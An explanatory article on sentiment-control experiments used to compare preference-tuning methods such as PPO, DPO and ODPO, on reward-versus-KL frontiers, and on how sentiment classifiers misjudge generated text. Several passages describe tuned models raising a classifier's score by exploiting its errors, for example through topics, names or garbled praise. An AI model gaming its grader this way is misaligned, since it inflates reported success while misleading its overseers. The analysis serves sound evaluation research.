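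In a third design, one model produces different sentiments on demand. Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-ctrl* is an example model made with the company's TRL training library. A tag placed before the prefix tells the model whether to write negative, neutral or positive text. Training used PPO on 51,200 samples, with a BERT classifier rewarding text that matched the tag. Given "I watched this movie when", the model continues with "it was released and was awful" under the negative tag (reward 3.1) and "I was younger it was wonderful" under the positive one (reward 4.2).

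A model that praised every film would do very well on a test that only asked for praise, but it would fail here whenever the tag was negative. These rewards still come from the classifier used in training, and they don't measure the quality of the writing. Another continuation also earns 4.2, even though it praises a film for the garbled "the best formula for comedy and is't just".

### How the versions compare

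Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, kept most of the DPO recipe but addressed the equal treatment of close and lopsided pairs. They sampled two continuations for each prefix, drew on 10,000 training prefixes, and tested on 256. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset inside the loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [log ratio of preferred − log ratio of rejected] − offset)

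The offset is the natural logarithm of the difference between the two rewards, so a larger difference requires a wider gap. A text's reward is the classifier's probability of "positive", plus 1 if the classifier labels the text positive. Rewards are therefore either below 0.5 or above 1.5.

This jump has a large effect on training. In the example above, the continuations with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.93 have rewards of 1.98 and 1.93, so the offset is ln 0.05, or about −3, and the loss starts at 0.05. For the continuations with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.04, the offset is +0.66 and the loss starts at 1.08. In ordinary DPO, the loss starts at 0.69 for both pairs. With this reward, ODPO therefore learns mostly from pairs that fall on opposite sides of the classifier's dividing line, and little from differences in degree between two positive continuations. It also inherits the classifier's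 mistakes near the line, where moving from 49% to 51% raises the reward by 1.02.

The table compares these versions with the Hugging Face tutorial described earlier. "Unclear" marks points that cannot be determined from the description of the experiment.

| Version | Prefix | Generator | Grader | Continuation | Score | Prefix scored too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | up to 64 tokens | GPT-2 | small classifier trained on IMDb | 48 tokens | 0 to 1 | unclear |
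| Rafailov and colleagues | 2–8 tokens | GPT-2-large | SiEBERT | not given | scale not given | probably |
| Pei and colleagues | 32 tokens | OPT-6.7B | BERT trained on IMDb | 64 tokens | share with the requested sentiment | unclear |
| Amini and colleagues | opening of a review, length not given | GPT-2-large | small classifier trained on IMDb | not given | probability of "positive" | unclear |
| Hugging Face tutorial | opening of a review | GPT-2 | small classifier trained on IMDb | 4–16 tokens | raw positive logit | yes |
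| Hugging Face, with tags | about 5 words, plus a tag | GPT-2 | BERT trained on IMDb | not given | raw score for matching the tag | not given |

Rafailov and colleagues probably score the prefix and continuation together, since their notation makes the probability of "positive" depend on both. The prefix is only two to eight tokens long, so including it hardly matters. They don't report the scale of the reward. The scale doesn't affect DPO's training, because the preference pairs record only which continuation scored higher, but it does affect PPO when it is trained directly on SiEBERT's output.

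The scores in this table can't be compared across rows, because the same model could reach 0.9 on short, open prefixes and do much worse on negative ones.

### When the prefix already has an opinion

Results can change considerably depending on whether the classifier scores the prefix along with the continuation. Suppose two tuning methods are tested on clearly negative prefixes, whose log odds of positive sentiment are −4, and clearly positive ones, whose log odds are +4. For simplicity, assume that the log odds of a whole text are the sum of those for the prefix and the continuation. Real classifiers process words in context and don't add scores like this, but the effect is similar.

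| | Log odds of continuation | Continuation alone | With negative prefix | With positive prefix | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0 | 50% | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| Method A | +3 | 95% | 27% | 99.9% | 63% |
| Method B | +5 | 99% | 73% | 99.99% | 87% |

A and B are nearly tied when the classifier scores only the continuations, but B leads by 23 points when it scores the same continuations together with their prefixes. Control effectiveness is the share of outputs that the classifier labels with the requested sentiment. On this measure, A does no better than the untuned model, because its texts with negative prefixes still score below one half, while B succeeds every time.

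Positive prefixes leave almost no room for improvement, so including them mainly dilutes the difference between methods. A more strongly negative prefix would also hide the difference, because at log odds of −10 even B's full texts would have less than a 1% chance of being positive.

Scoring only the continuation can also give the wrong result, because its sentiment may depend on the prefix. After "Nobody could call this film", the word "dull" is a compliment, but a classifier that saw only "dull" would probably label it negative. One solution is to score the prefix with and without the continuation and report the difference. Another is to keep prefixes so short that they rarely express an opinion, as Rafailov and colleagues did.

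In a companion experiment on toxic language, Pei and colleagues measured how including the prefix in the scored text affects the result. They used 1,000 highly toxic prefixes and Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. PREADD cut average toxicity by 20%, from 0.375 to 0.299, when Perspective scored only the continuations, and by 2%, from 0.757 to 0.742, when it scored the prefix and continuation together.

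People also rated 400 continuations from each model and were told to ignore how toxic the prefix was. They judged 56% of the untuned model's continuations toxic, compared with 44% of PREADD's. The score for the full text had barely shown this difference.

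## What does the trade-off between reward and drift measure?

Almost any tuning method can raise a model's sentiment score by letting the model move further from the reference model. Researchers therefore report the score, which is the reward, together with the KL divergence from the reference model, and compare methods by the highest reward each one reaches at a given divergence. The resulting curve is the *reward-KL frontier*. It has a theoretical limit, and knowing roughly where that limit lies makes many published results easier to interpret.

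### The best model for a given penalty

For each prefix, PPO and DPO both aim to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL divergence

Written as a single average over the tuned model's continuations, this is:

average of [reward − β × ln(tuned probability / reference probability)]

To find the best tuned model, Rafailov and colleagues compare it with a target model, the one whose formula appeared in the description of DPO:

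target probability = reference probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Solving this for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, and substituting the result into the average cancels the reference probabilities and leaves:

β × ln Z − β × (KL divergence of the tuned model from the target model)

Z depends on the prefix, the reward and the reference model, so training can change only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best tuned model is the target model itself.

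This model can generate exactly the continuations that the reference model can, but with different probabilities. Two continuations with the same reward keep the relative probability they had under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the limit for their mock task.

The derivation works for any fixed reward, even one a reader would disagree with. It assumes that the tuned model can produce any set of probabilities. A real network falls somewhat short of this because it uses the same weights for every prefix and trains for a limited time.

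### An example with two outcomes

Suppose half of the reference model's continuations are positive, with a reward of 1, and half are negative, with a reward of 0. If β is 1, the formula multiplies the weight of each positive continuation by e, about 2.72, and leaves the negative ones unchanged. The positive share becomes 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. The divergence is 0.73 × ln(0.73 / 0.5) + 0.27 × ln(0.27 / 0.5), or about 0.11 nats.

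| β | Positive continuations | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | ln 2, about 0.69 |

Each improvement takes more drift than the last. Going from 50% to 73% takes 0.11 nats, going on to 88% takes another 0.22, and the remaining 12 percentage points take 0.37. The limit always flattens like this, and β is its slope. Where β is 0.5, a little more drift raises reward at a rate of 0.5 per nat.

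If half of the reference model's continuations are positive, the tuned model can write only positive ones with a drift of just 0.69 nats, by dropping the negative half and doubling the probability of the rest. More generally, if a fraction s of the reference model's continuations are positive, dropping the others produces a drift of ln(1 / s). In the experiment by Pei and colleagues, 14.1% of the untuned model's continuations were positive after negative openings, so writing only positive ones there would require a drift of at least 1.96 nats.

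Comparing methods by reward alone can mislead. In the same example, suppose method A reaches 88% at 0.33 nats and method B reaches 95% at 2 nats. B has the higher reward, but A achieves the highest reward possible at its divergence. If A stayed equally efficient at a lower β, it could reach 95% at about 0.5 nats, a quarter of B's divergence.

A head-to-head win rate has the same weakness, because a model can win more comparisons by drifting further. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to choose which pairs to label. The researchers tuned GPT-2 with PPO on movie reviews, using either the chosen pairs or four times as many random ones. The model trained on the chosen pairs won 60% of comparisons on the classifier's score. That is good evidence of a higher score from fewer labels, but some of the gain could come from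 greater drift.

### What do 3 to 12 nats buy?

Rafailov and colleagues set PPO's target divergence at 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, all far above the 0.69 nats in the example. If a model produces only a fraction of the reference model's continuations and keeps their relative probabilities, its divergence from the reference model is the logarithm of one over that fraction.

| KL divergence | Share of the reference model's continuations it could keep |
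|---|---|
| 0.69 nats | 1 in 2 |
| 3 nats | 1 in 20 |
| 6 nats | 1 in 400 |
| 9 nats | 1 in 8,100 |
| 12 nats | 1 in 163,000 |

Even at the lowest PPO target, then, an ideal model could write only positive reviews when just 5% of the reference model's continuations were positive. After a short prefix, the share of positive continuations is much higher than that.

The total divergence has two parts: the change in how often the model writes each sentiment, and the average change among continuations of the same sentiment. In the two-outcome example, the first part can't exceed 0.69 nats. If a model has drifted by 3 nats, at least 2.3 of them must come from the second part.

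Some of that divergence can still raise the reward. A classifier may give 93% to "worth seeing" and 99.8% to "one of the best films ever made", so the model gets a higher reward by favouring the stronger phrase. Best-of-N sampling shows how much divergence this can add. With 16 samples, the usual formula for its divergence, ln N − (N − 1) / N, gives 1.84 nats. This is nearly exact if the classifier gives every continuation a different score and no single text is very likely. If the reward were only 1 or 0, with ties broken at random, the true figure would be 0.69, because 16 samples almost always include a positive one. The other 1.14 nats come from choosing the highest-scoring continuation among several positive ones.

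*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula can overstate the true divergence by any amount when the best continuation has a fixed probability under the reference model and N keeps growing. Once N is large, the samples almost always include that continuation, so the output distribution barely changes while the formula's value keeps rising. A frontier computed with the formula can therefore make best-of-N look less efficient than it is.

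Drift can also increase without raising reward, so the total divergence doesn't show how much of the drift was towards praise. If a tuned model began every review with a neutral phrase that the reference model used one time in 20, this would add 3 nats to the divergence without making any review more positive. Changes in length, in the films mentioned or in preferred phrases also add to the total, and at high divergences some of the drift may be towards nonsense.

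### The same β on different scales

Multiplying both β and every reward by 10 leaves reward / β unchanged, so the best model is the same. A value such as 0.1 for β therefore means little unless we also know the scale of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prefix also leaves the best model unchanged, because the normalizing term Z cancels the constant.

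Switching from a probability to log odds is a bigger change, because it stretches some differences more than others. The next table compares two continuations that the classifier rates 98% and 93% likely to be positive. It shows how much the best model raises the probability of the first relative to the second when β is 0.1.

| Reward | Difference in reward | Change in relative probability |
|---|---|---|
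| Probability of "positive" | 0.05 | × 1.6 |
| Probability of "positive" minus probability of "negative" | 0.10 | × 2.7 |
| Log odds | 1.31 | × 470,000 |

Doubling β makes the second reward equivalent to the first, but no value of β does this for log odds.

ODPO's reward jumps by about one point at the classifier's dividing line, which distorts the scale in a different place. If this reward were used directly in the formula with β at 0.1, the probability of a continuation rated 51% relative to one rated 49% would rise by a factor of about 27,000. With the plain probability as the reward, the factor would be 1.2. ODPO uses the reward only to set an offset, but on a frontier plotted with it, most of the measured gain would come from moving text across the line, so Amini and colleagues sensibly plotted the probability.

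Because DPO's preference pairs leave out the size of the reward, its β is not comparable to PPO's. Plotting the measured divergence avoids the need to match them.

### How did DPO beat PPO in 2023?

The DPO paper tested several methods on GPT-2-large, including DPO, PPO with a learned reward, and two versions of PPO trained directly on SiEBERT's score. One of these two versions used a software library's standard settings. The other was Rafailov and colleagues' own, with normalised rewards, further tuning and 1,024 samples per update. They also tested unlikelihood training, with its penalty weighted at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and imitation of the preferred continuations with different random seeds.

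DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with the versions of PPO that trained on the same score used for grading.

DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even though it was trained only on which of two continuations SiEBERT scored higher, while PPO used the scores themselves. The theoretical limit on reward at a given divergence is the same for both methods, so better models must have existed at the divergences PPO reached. The difference between the two methods therefore reflects how well each one optimized the reward.

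Rafailov and colleagues have a possible explanation. PPO adjusts the model according to whether a continuation scored better or worse than expected for its prefix. A second network usually predicts the expected reward, and its errors make the updates noisier. A wrong prediction may lead PPO to reinforce a mediocre continuation after an easy prefix, or discourage a good one after a hard prefix. DPO compares two continuations of the same prefix, so whatever they have in common cancels out. This is plausible, but the movie-review experiment didn't test it separately from the other differences between the methods.

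The result supports the narrow claim that DPO was very efficient at raising a known score with one small model and short prefixes. It doesn't establish which model's reviews a reader would have found warmer.

It's also hard to know how much of the gap was due to PPO's settings. Rafailov and colleagues changed the library's version of PPO to improve it, so its performance depended on such choices, and more tuning might have helped further. The number of runs suggests that they trained each setting only once. Three versions of PPO with four targets each account for 12 of the 22 runs, and DPO and unlikelihood account for four each, which leaves two for imitation. The graph has many more than 22 points because the researchers measured each model every 100 steps, but points from the same run aren't independent. Repeated runs with different seeds would show how much the frontiers vary.

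### Preferences without noise

DPO's success is also a little surprising because SiEBERT's noise-free labels break the Bradley-Terry assumption behind it. Under Bradley-Terry, a 98% chance of winning requires a reward lead of 3.9 points, a 99.99% chance requires 9.2, and a 100% chance would require an infinite lead. Noise-free labels give the higher-rated review a 100% chance in every pair, even when both reviews are glowing and SiEBERT rates them 98% and 93%.

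The infinite lead weakens the KL penalty. DPO treats β times the gap between the two log ratios as the lead, so an infinite lead requires an infinite gap for any β. A higher β can only slow the drift during a finite training run.

In 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep DPO from overfitting its pairs in this way, as Amini and colleagues describe it. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, which Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, write in a form equivalent to this:

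loss = (gap between the two log ratios − 1 / (2β))²

When β is 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 nats. The pair in the earlier DPO example, with log ratios of +2 and −3, already has that gap, so IPO would not widen it. DPO would keep widening it, because its implied probability for the correct choice is only 62%. When β is 1, IPO's target gap is half a nat. In IPO, β therefore limits the drift even when the same continuation always wins.

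In the movie-review test, DPO probably did well because training stopped long before the gaps became extreme. The low learning rate helped, and so did measuring the model every 100 steps, since early checkpoints have had less time to drift. Some points on DPO's frontier may therefore have low divergence more because training was short than because β was high.

### The 2024 case against DPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a counterexample with three possible answers. The training data rank the first answer above the second, and the reference model never gives the third.

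| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A possible result of DPO | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Result of PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

DPO's loss compares only the first and second answers. It reaches its minimum once the second has a probability of zero, even if the third has most of the probability. PPO samples from the model during training and applies the KL penalty to every sample, so the third answer would receive an infinite penalty.

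A real language model gives every text some small probability, so the drift would be large but finite. If the reference model gave the third answer once in a billion times and split the rest evenly between the other two, DPO's model would have drifted by about 18 nats, which would be visible on a reward-KL graph. DPO's strong frontier in 2023 therefore suggests that the problem was not severe on movie reviews, where 150,000 pairs covered much of what the reference model tended to write after short prefixes. The counterexample proves that DPO can fail this way but does not show how often it does.

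*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that adjusts sound settings in response to requests. With a low β, the DPO-trained model no longer reliably produced output in the required format. The paper suggests this happened because good examples became less probable along with the bad ones, which DPO's loss allows. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output penalized each formatting error, and the model learned to avoid such errors.

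These examples belong to a wider debate about online training, which uses text from the current model, and offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares the two on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot preferences. Online training generally performed better at the same divergence, and its best results were better on all four datasets. With both methods, performance rose and then fell as divergence increased.

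This seems to contradict the 2023 result, since PPO is online and standard DPO is offline. But the tasks differ, and a classifier's score for a short review is easier to learn than people's opinions of a chatbot's answer. Researchers can also bring DPO closer to online training by alternating it with fresh sampling and labelling, so a comparison of online and offline training isn't the same as a comparison of PPO and DPO.

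The cause of the gap is still uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that the earlier work found neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data to be a convincing explanation. The paper hypothesizes that offline methods restrain the model poorly because their pairs come from a different model. The pairs resemble the tuned model's text at the start of DPO training but resemble it less as the model drifts, so a loss computed on them becomes a weaker check on what the model writes. If this is right, DPO should do best at low divergences, and short movie-review runs would suit it well.

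### Two attempts to improve on DPO

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO at 14 values of β, from 0.1 to 5, and sampled twice from each tuned model, which gave 28 points per method. They then found the Pareto front, the set of points for which no other point has both higher reward and lower divergence.

| Preference pairs | Points on the front that came from ODPO |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% |
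| 7,500 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

ODPO did better overall, most clearly with the fewest pairs, but these percentages don't measure how far ahead it was. A method with two of the three points on the front would get about 66%, and a method could have every point on the front while being only slightly better. Picking the best of 28 noisy points also favours those that scored well by chance, and drawing two samples from each model doesn't show how much separate training runs would differ. With 10,000 pairs, the positive share came close to its maximum, but the divergence was about ten times as high as with 7,500.

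In a further test with 5,000 pairs, taking the logarithm of the reward difference made the offset more efficient. ODPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 nats, while the version without the logarithm needed about 1 nat. If the divergence is measured over whole continuations and half of the reference model's continuations were positive, making 80% positive requires at least 0.19 nats, about half of what ODPO used. The same classifier supplied the offsets and graded the results, so the comparison only measures how efficiently each version raised that classifier's score.

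Lu and colleagues took a more unusual approach and had GPT-4 invent loss functions. A program trained a chat model with each one and sent its benchmark score back to GPT-4, which then proposed another. After about 100 attempts, they chose a loss they call DiscoPOP. If g is β times the gap between the log ratios, the loss is:

loss = (1 − w) × ln(1 + e^(−g)) + w × e^(−g), where w = σ(g / 0.05)

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss. The second is an exponential loss, which takes over as g becomes positive.

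The search for the new loss did not use the movie-review test, so the test was a fair check on whether the loss worked on a different task. Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate continuations of up to 60 tokens, graded them with SiEBERT, and averaged ten samples from each model. With β at 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP had a better combination of reward and divergence than DPO. Its lead over the best of the other losses was slight.

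The frontier leaves out DiscoPOP's failures, because it includes only values of β at which training converged. With β at 2.5 or 5, the loss spiked and the model collapsed. With β at 0.01, the model mostly wrote negative reviews and scored about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a dip in the loss, and the formula makes this plausible. The loss starts at 0.85, first rises to 0.88 if the model moves slightly towards the preferred continuation, and falls to 0.79 if it moves slightly towards the rejected one, so training can settle on the rejected side. For the loss to fall below 0.79 on the preferred side, g has to pass about 0.25. This takes a gap of 5 nats when β is 0.05, the value used throughout the search, but 25 nats when β is 0.01.

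Lu and colleagues report that both DPO and DiscoPOP drifted further and earned less reward at β values of 0.5 and 1, although a higher β penalizes drift more strongly and should reduce it. Evidently, β was not the only thing controlling the divergence in these runs. Their learning rate was 50 times the default in the DPO paper, which may have contributed.

### What have newer runs added?

Some experiments since 2025 have used larger models. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) repeats the short-prefix test with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, which has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-2-large. A classifier built for Twitter posts supplied the training reward, and SiEBERT independently graded the results. The experiment measured reward and divergence every ten steps, but its purpose was to compare ways of protecting the privacy of the people who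 supply preferences. It doesn't settle whether DPO or PPO is more efficient in larger models.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares the two only by score. A language model judged how likely each continuation was to be positive.

| Model | Likelihood of positive sentiment |
|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 89.6 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 91.8 |
| DPO | 95.0 |
| PPO with a "pessimistic" reward model and no KL penalty | 98.3 |

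A pessimistic reward model is meant to underestimate reward when its predictions are uncertain, so that PPO gains less by exploiting its errors. PPO with this reward model finished ahead of DPO, while ordinary PPO again finished behind, so PPO's ranking depends heavily on its reward model. Without the divergences, we can't tell whether the pessimistic version was more efficient or just moved further from the untuned model. The untuned model's output was also very positive already. If 89.6% of its continuations were positive, an ideal method could reach 100% with a divergence of only 0.11 nats, which leaves little room to separate the methods on sentiment.

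In 2026, Han and colleagues used GPT-2-large and SiEBERT again to study which preference pairs are most useful for DPO. They trained on 175 pairs, at most one per prefix, while the original experiment used 150,000. Each point on their frontier is the final model from one run at one value of β, so the effect of β is easier to see than on a graph that also includes models from partway through training.

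### Nats per token and nats per review

Rafailov and colleagues add up the divergence over all the tokens in a continuation, and Han and colleagues also measure it for the whole text. Zhang and colleagues report it per token. In one of their 2026 experiments, they started from a DPO-tuned model and added a controller that alters its internal activations. At one strength, four versions of the controller gave these results, with reward on a scale from −1 to 1:

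| Reward | KL divergence per token (nats) | Total over 24 tokens | Total over 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.916 | 0.024 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.941 | 0.028 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.945 | 0.033 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.963 | 0.043 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The totals are per-token figures converted for two possible lengths. Over 60 tokens, a divergence of 0.043 per token is similar in size to PPO's target of 3 nats, so comparing the two numbers directly would make it look as if the controller had barely changed the model. Length also affects the comparison within a single experiment, because a tuned model that learns to write shorter reviews can lower its total divergence without changing its divergence per token. Across the four versions, each gain in reward came with more drift, so none beats another on both measures.

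Labels for the divergence aren't always reliable. In *PITA*, Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) left TinyLlama's weights unchanged and used a second network to adjust its token probabilities during generation. They compared three ways of training that network: Q#, which uses the classifier's score directly; Q#-HF, which first learns a reward model from preferences; and PITA, which learns from preferences without a reward model. Each prefix was 60 tokens long, and the reward was the classifier's positive logit for the prefix and continuation together.

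| Method | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | −0.52 | 0 |
| Q#-HF | −0.44 | 5.22 |
| PITA | 0.01 | 7.27 |
| Q# | 0.22 | 7.51 |

The divergence figures are probably totals for whole continuations, although Bobbili and colleagues call the divergence "token-level". If 7.27 nats were the average per token, a typical token would be about 1,400 times as probable with PITA as without it, and the total for 60 tokens would be 436 nats. The continuation in their paper is ordinary English, which would be almost impossible at that level of drift.

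PITA earned a higher reward than Q#-HF but also drifted further, so the table alone doesn't show which is more efficient. If PITA were used for 72% of continuations and the untuned model for the rest, the average reward would be about −0.14, clearly better than Q#-HF's −0.44. The mixture's divergence from the untuned model would be at most 72% of PITA's, or 5.22 nats. By the same reasoning, mixing Q# with the untuned model would beat PITA, so access to the classifier's score was still an advantage. All of these gains are measured by the classifier. In the example that Bobbili and colleagues print, the opening says that nearly all of the film's acting is "off the mark", but PITA's continuation calls the acting excellent.

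## How well do sentiment classifiers judge text that models write?

Many sentiment-control tests grade text with SiEBERT, distilbert-imdb, or a version of DistilBERT trained on the SST-2 benchmark. Each classifier correctly labels more than nine in ten texts from its own benchmark. But people wrote all of those texts, and a tuned model's continuations can be shorter, stranger and more one-sided.

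### What the graders learned from

SiEBERT is based on RoBERTa-large, while distilbert-imdb and DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2 are based on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of Google's BERT. Hugging Face's page for each model lists its accuracy.

| | SiEBERT | distilbert-imdb | DistilBERT SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 15 collections of reviews, tweets and other texts, including IMDb | IMDb reviews | sentences and phrases from movie reviews |
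| Accuracy on its own benchmark | 93.2% on average | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy on IMDb | 96.0% | 92.8% | 80.6% |

DistilBERT SST-2 scores almost 11 points lower on IMDb than on its own benchmark, although both consist of movie reviews. The difference in length probably explains much of the drop, since SST-2 contains single sentences and an IMDb review can run to several paragraphs.

SiEBERT's 96.0% accuracy on IMDb is less precise than it looks. Each of its 15 accuracy figures is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that each test set held about 200 texts. If so, chance alone could have moved the IMDb figure by almost three points in either direction.

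For labelling preference pairs, the order of two scores matters more than either label. Hugging Face reports that distilbert-imdb gives the positive review the higher score in 97.9% of random pairs of one positive and one negative IMDb review. This figure doesn't cover the many pairs in DPO training that consist of two positive continuations. IMDb's labels have only two values, so they don't show which of two positive reviews is more positive.

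SiEBERT and distilbert-imdb were both trained on IMDb reviews. Most tests also take their prefixes from these reviews, and researchers fine-tune the generator on them. This overlap helps the classifier because it grades text in a style it was trained on. But the generator and the classifier can also learn the same accidental patterns, such as horror films tending to get unfavourable reviews. The classifier may also have been trained on the full review and its label, in which case a long prefix could be enough for it to reproduce that label.

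### Short, unfinished and odd text

Two of SiEBERT's 15 collections come from the same source, one of product reviews and the other of review titles, so comparing them is a good test of how length affects accuracy. SiEBERT correctly labels 98.0% of the reviews but only 87.0% of the titles, so its error rate is more than six times as high on titles. DistilBERT SST-2's accuracy falls from 84.7% on reviews to 65.5% on titles. The continuations in Hugging Face's tutorial, at 4 to 16 tokens, are closer in length to a title than to a review. They may be harder to judge than titles, because people usually write a title to sum up their opinion, while the next ten words of a review might only describe the plot.

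*More than a Feeling* (Hartmann, Heitmann and colleagues, 2023), by the developers of SiEBERT, found the same thing on a larger scale, combining results from 272 datasets with 12 million labelled texts. Classifiers built on pretrained language models did best, with accuracy over 20 percentage points higher than that of established word lists, but they could still do worse than popular leaderboards suggest. Hartmann and colleagues advise considering the length of the texts and the number of sentiment categories when deciding what accuracy to expect.

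SiEBERT's developers also tested it on unfamiliar text by training it on 14 of the 15 collections and testing it on the one left out. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average. That is a good result, but some of the collections are very similar. At least three contain movie reviews, so a version trained without IMDb would still have trained on the other two. The gap between training and test text is much larger when a product-review classifier grades fiction, as in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, where readers preferred the human-trained model to the classifier-trained one 77% of the time.

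A language model often stops at a fixed number of tokens, so the classifier may also have to score an unfinished review, unlike the complete reviews that people write. For example, a continuation might read, "I was sure I'd hate this film, and for the first hour I did, but then". Most of these words express a complaint, but a reader would expect praise to come next.

Some machine text has no clear meaning. When asked to rewrite a complaint about a game as positive, one older system produced "this is the best knife i have no room with a long time". A reader can reject this as nonsense, but a binary classifier must still score it between positive and negative, and "best" is the only obvious clue.

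### Reviews with a few words changed

A harder test is to edit a review just enough to reverse its sentiment and see whether the classifier's label changes too. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired online workers to edit 2,500 IMDb reviews this way while keeping them coherent. The researchers then trained several kinds of classifier on 19,000 ordinary reviews and tested them on 488 of the original reviews and their edited versions.

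| Classifier | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (uses word frequencies, ignores word order) | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| Support vector machine (also ignores word order) | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| Recurrent network | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The first classifier did worse than guessing. Most of the words in an edited review come from the original, so a classifier that relies on the wrong ones will tend to repeat the original label. BERT's accuracy fell by only about 5 points. When Kaushik and colleagues added 1,707 edited reviews to its training data, its accuracy on edited reviews rose to 93.9%, with no loss on the originals. BERT could therefore make these distinctions, but it had not learned all of them from ordinary reviews.

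In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers rather than hired workers made the edits. A contrast set is a group of texts that differ slightly from a test example, usually by enough to change the correct label. In one negative review, the editors changed "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious" and replaced a complaint that the film fails to connect with its audience by praise for the deep connection it creates. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. Researchers who had not made the edits scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people as the originals.

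BERT labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. Its error rates on the two versions were 6.2% and 15.8%, which add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs in which it made a mistake, so it almost never got both versions wrong. In about 22% of pairs, it must have given the same label to a review and its opposite.

These experiments are from 2019 and 2020. SiEBERT is larger than the BERT model Kaushik and colleagues used, and was trained on more varied text, so it would probably lose less accuracy. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a classifier's weaknesses but can't prove it has none.

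Like the edited reviews, text from a tuned model keeps the subjects and style of IMDb reviews while changing the opinion, especially when the model has to follow a negative prefix with positive text. But the editors tried to change as little as possible, while a tuned model can write "a wonderful film, I loved every minute". A classifier might label such text more accurately than it labels ordinary reviews.

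### What confuses a classifier?

Negation is difficult because the same word can appear in praise and in a complaint. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) asked people to reverse the sentiment of sentences from Yelp reviews. The writers sometimes kept the sentiment word and changed the words around it, turning "don't like" into "like" and "below average" into "above average". A classifier that ignores word order is unlikely to judge such sentences correctly. BERT can take word order into account, but Kaushik and colleagues report accuracy for all kinds of edit together, so we can't tell how much of its drop in accuracy was due to negation.

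Sarcasm can make a review negative while leaving its words of praise in place. One of Kaushik and colleagues' editors took a review that credited a film with a deep and realistic view, put both adjectives in quotation marks, and added "who are they kidding?". Other editors weakened praise without removing it, for example by changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic".

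Mixed text is a problem for any classifier with only two labels. One generated review of a painting begins by calling it very nice and ends with broken pieces hanging crooked on the wall. A single score can't distinguish this from a review that has no opinion. Neutral text doesn't reliably score near 50% either. In the comments on *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, people tried DistilBERT SST-2 on everyday sentences. It rated a suggestion to go out for barbecue as 98.4% likely to be negative. "Let's go eat babies" was 97.2% likely to be positive. "Let's go eat locusts" was 93.3% likely to be negative, but adding the word "curried" made it 69.4% likely to be positive. Discarding texts with middling scores would therefore not remove all the neutral ones.

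Classifiers also mistake a text's subject for an opinion about it. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple word-based classifiers treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. These associations hold on average in IMDb, but calling a film a horror film is not criticism. In another experiment, the researchers deleted from the training reviews the passages that the editors had changed, which removed most of the opinion. Three of the classifiers trained on what was left still labelled 58% to 60% of complete reviews correctly, while BERT scored 49%, no better than chance. A tuned model could still raise a simpler classifier's score by writing about romances instead of horror films.

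Names can also shift a score. Hugging Face tested DistilBERT SST-2 on sentences of the form "This film was filmed in" followed by a country. The probability of "positive" was 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. That is a difference of 4.5 in log odds, enough for the classifier to score a clear complaint as praise. This bias matters less if a model mentions the same countries before and after tuning, because it affects both scores equally. But if tuning changes which countries or people the model writes about, part of the measured gain in sentiment may come from the names.

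### How errors change the measured result

Two numbers describe how often a binary classifier is right. Its sensitivity is the share of truly positive texts that it labels positive, and its specificity is the share of truly negative texts that it labels negative. Here, "truly" refers to the label a careful reader would choose. The share of texts that the classifier labels positive is then:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

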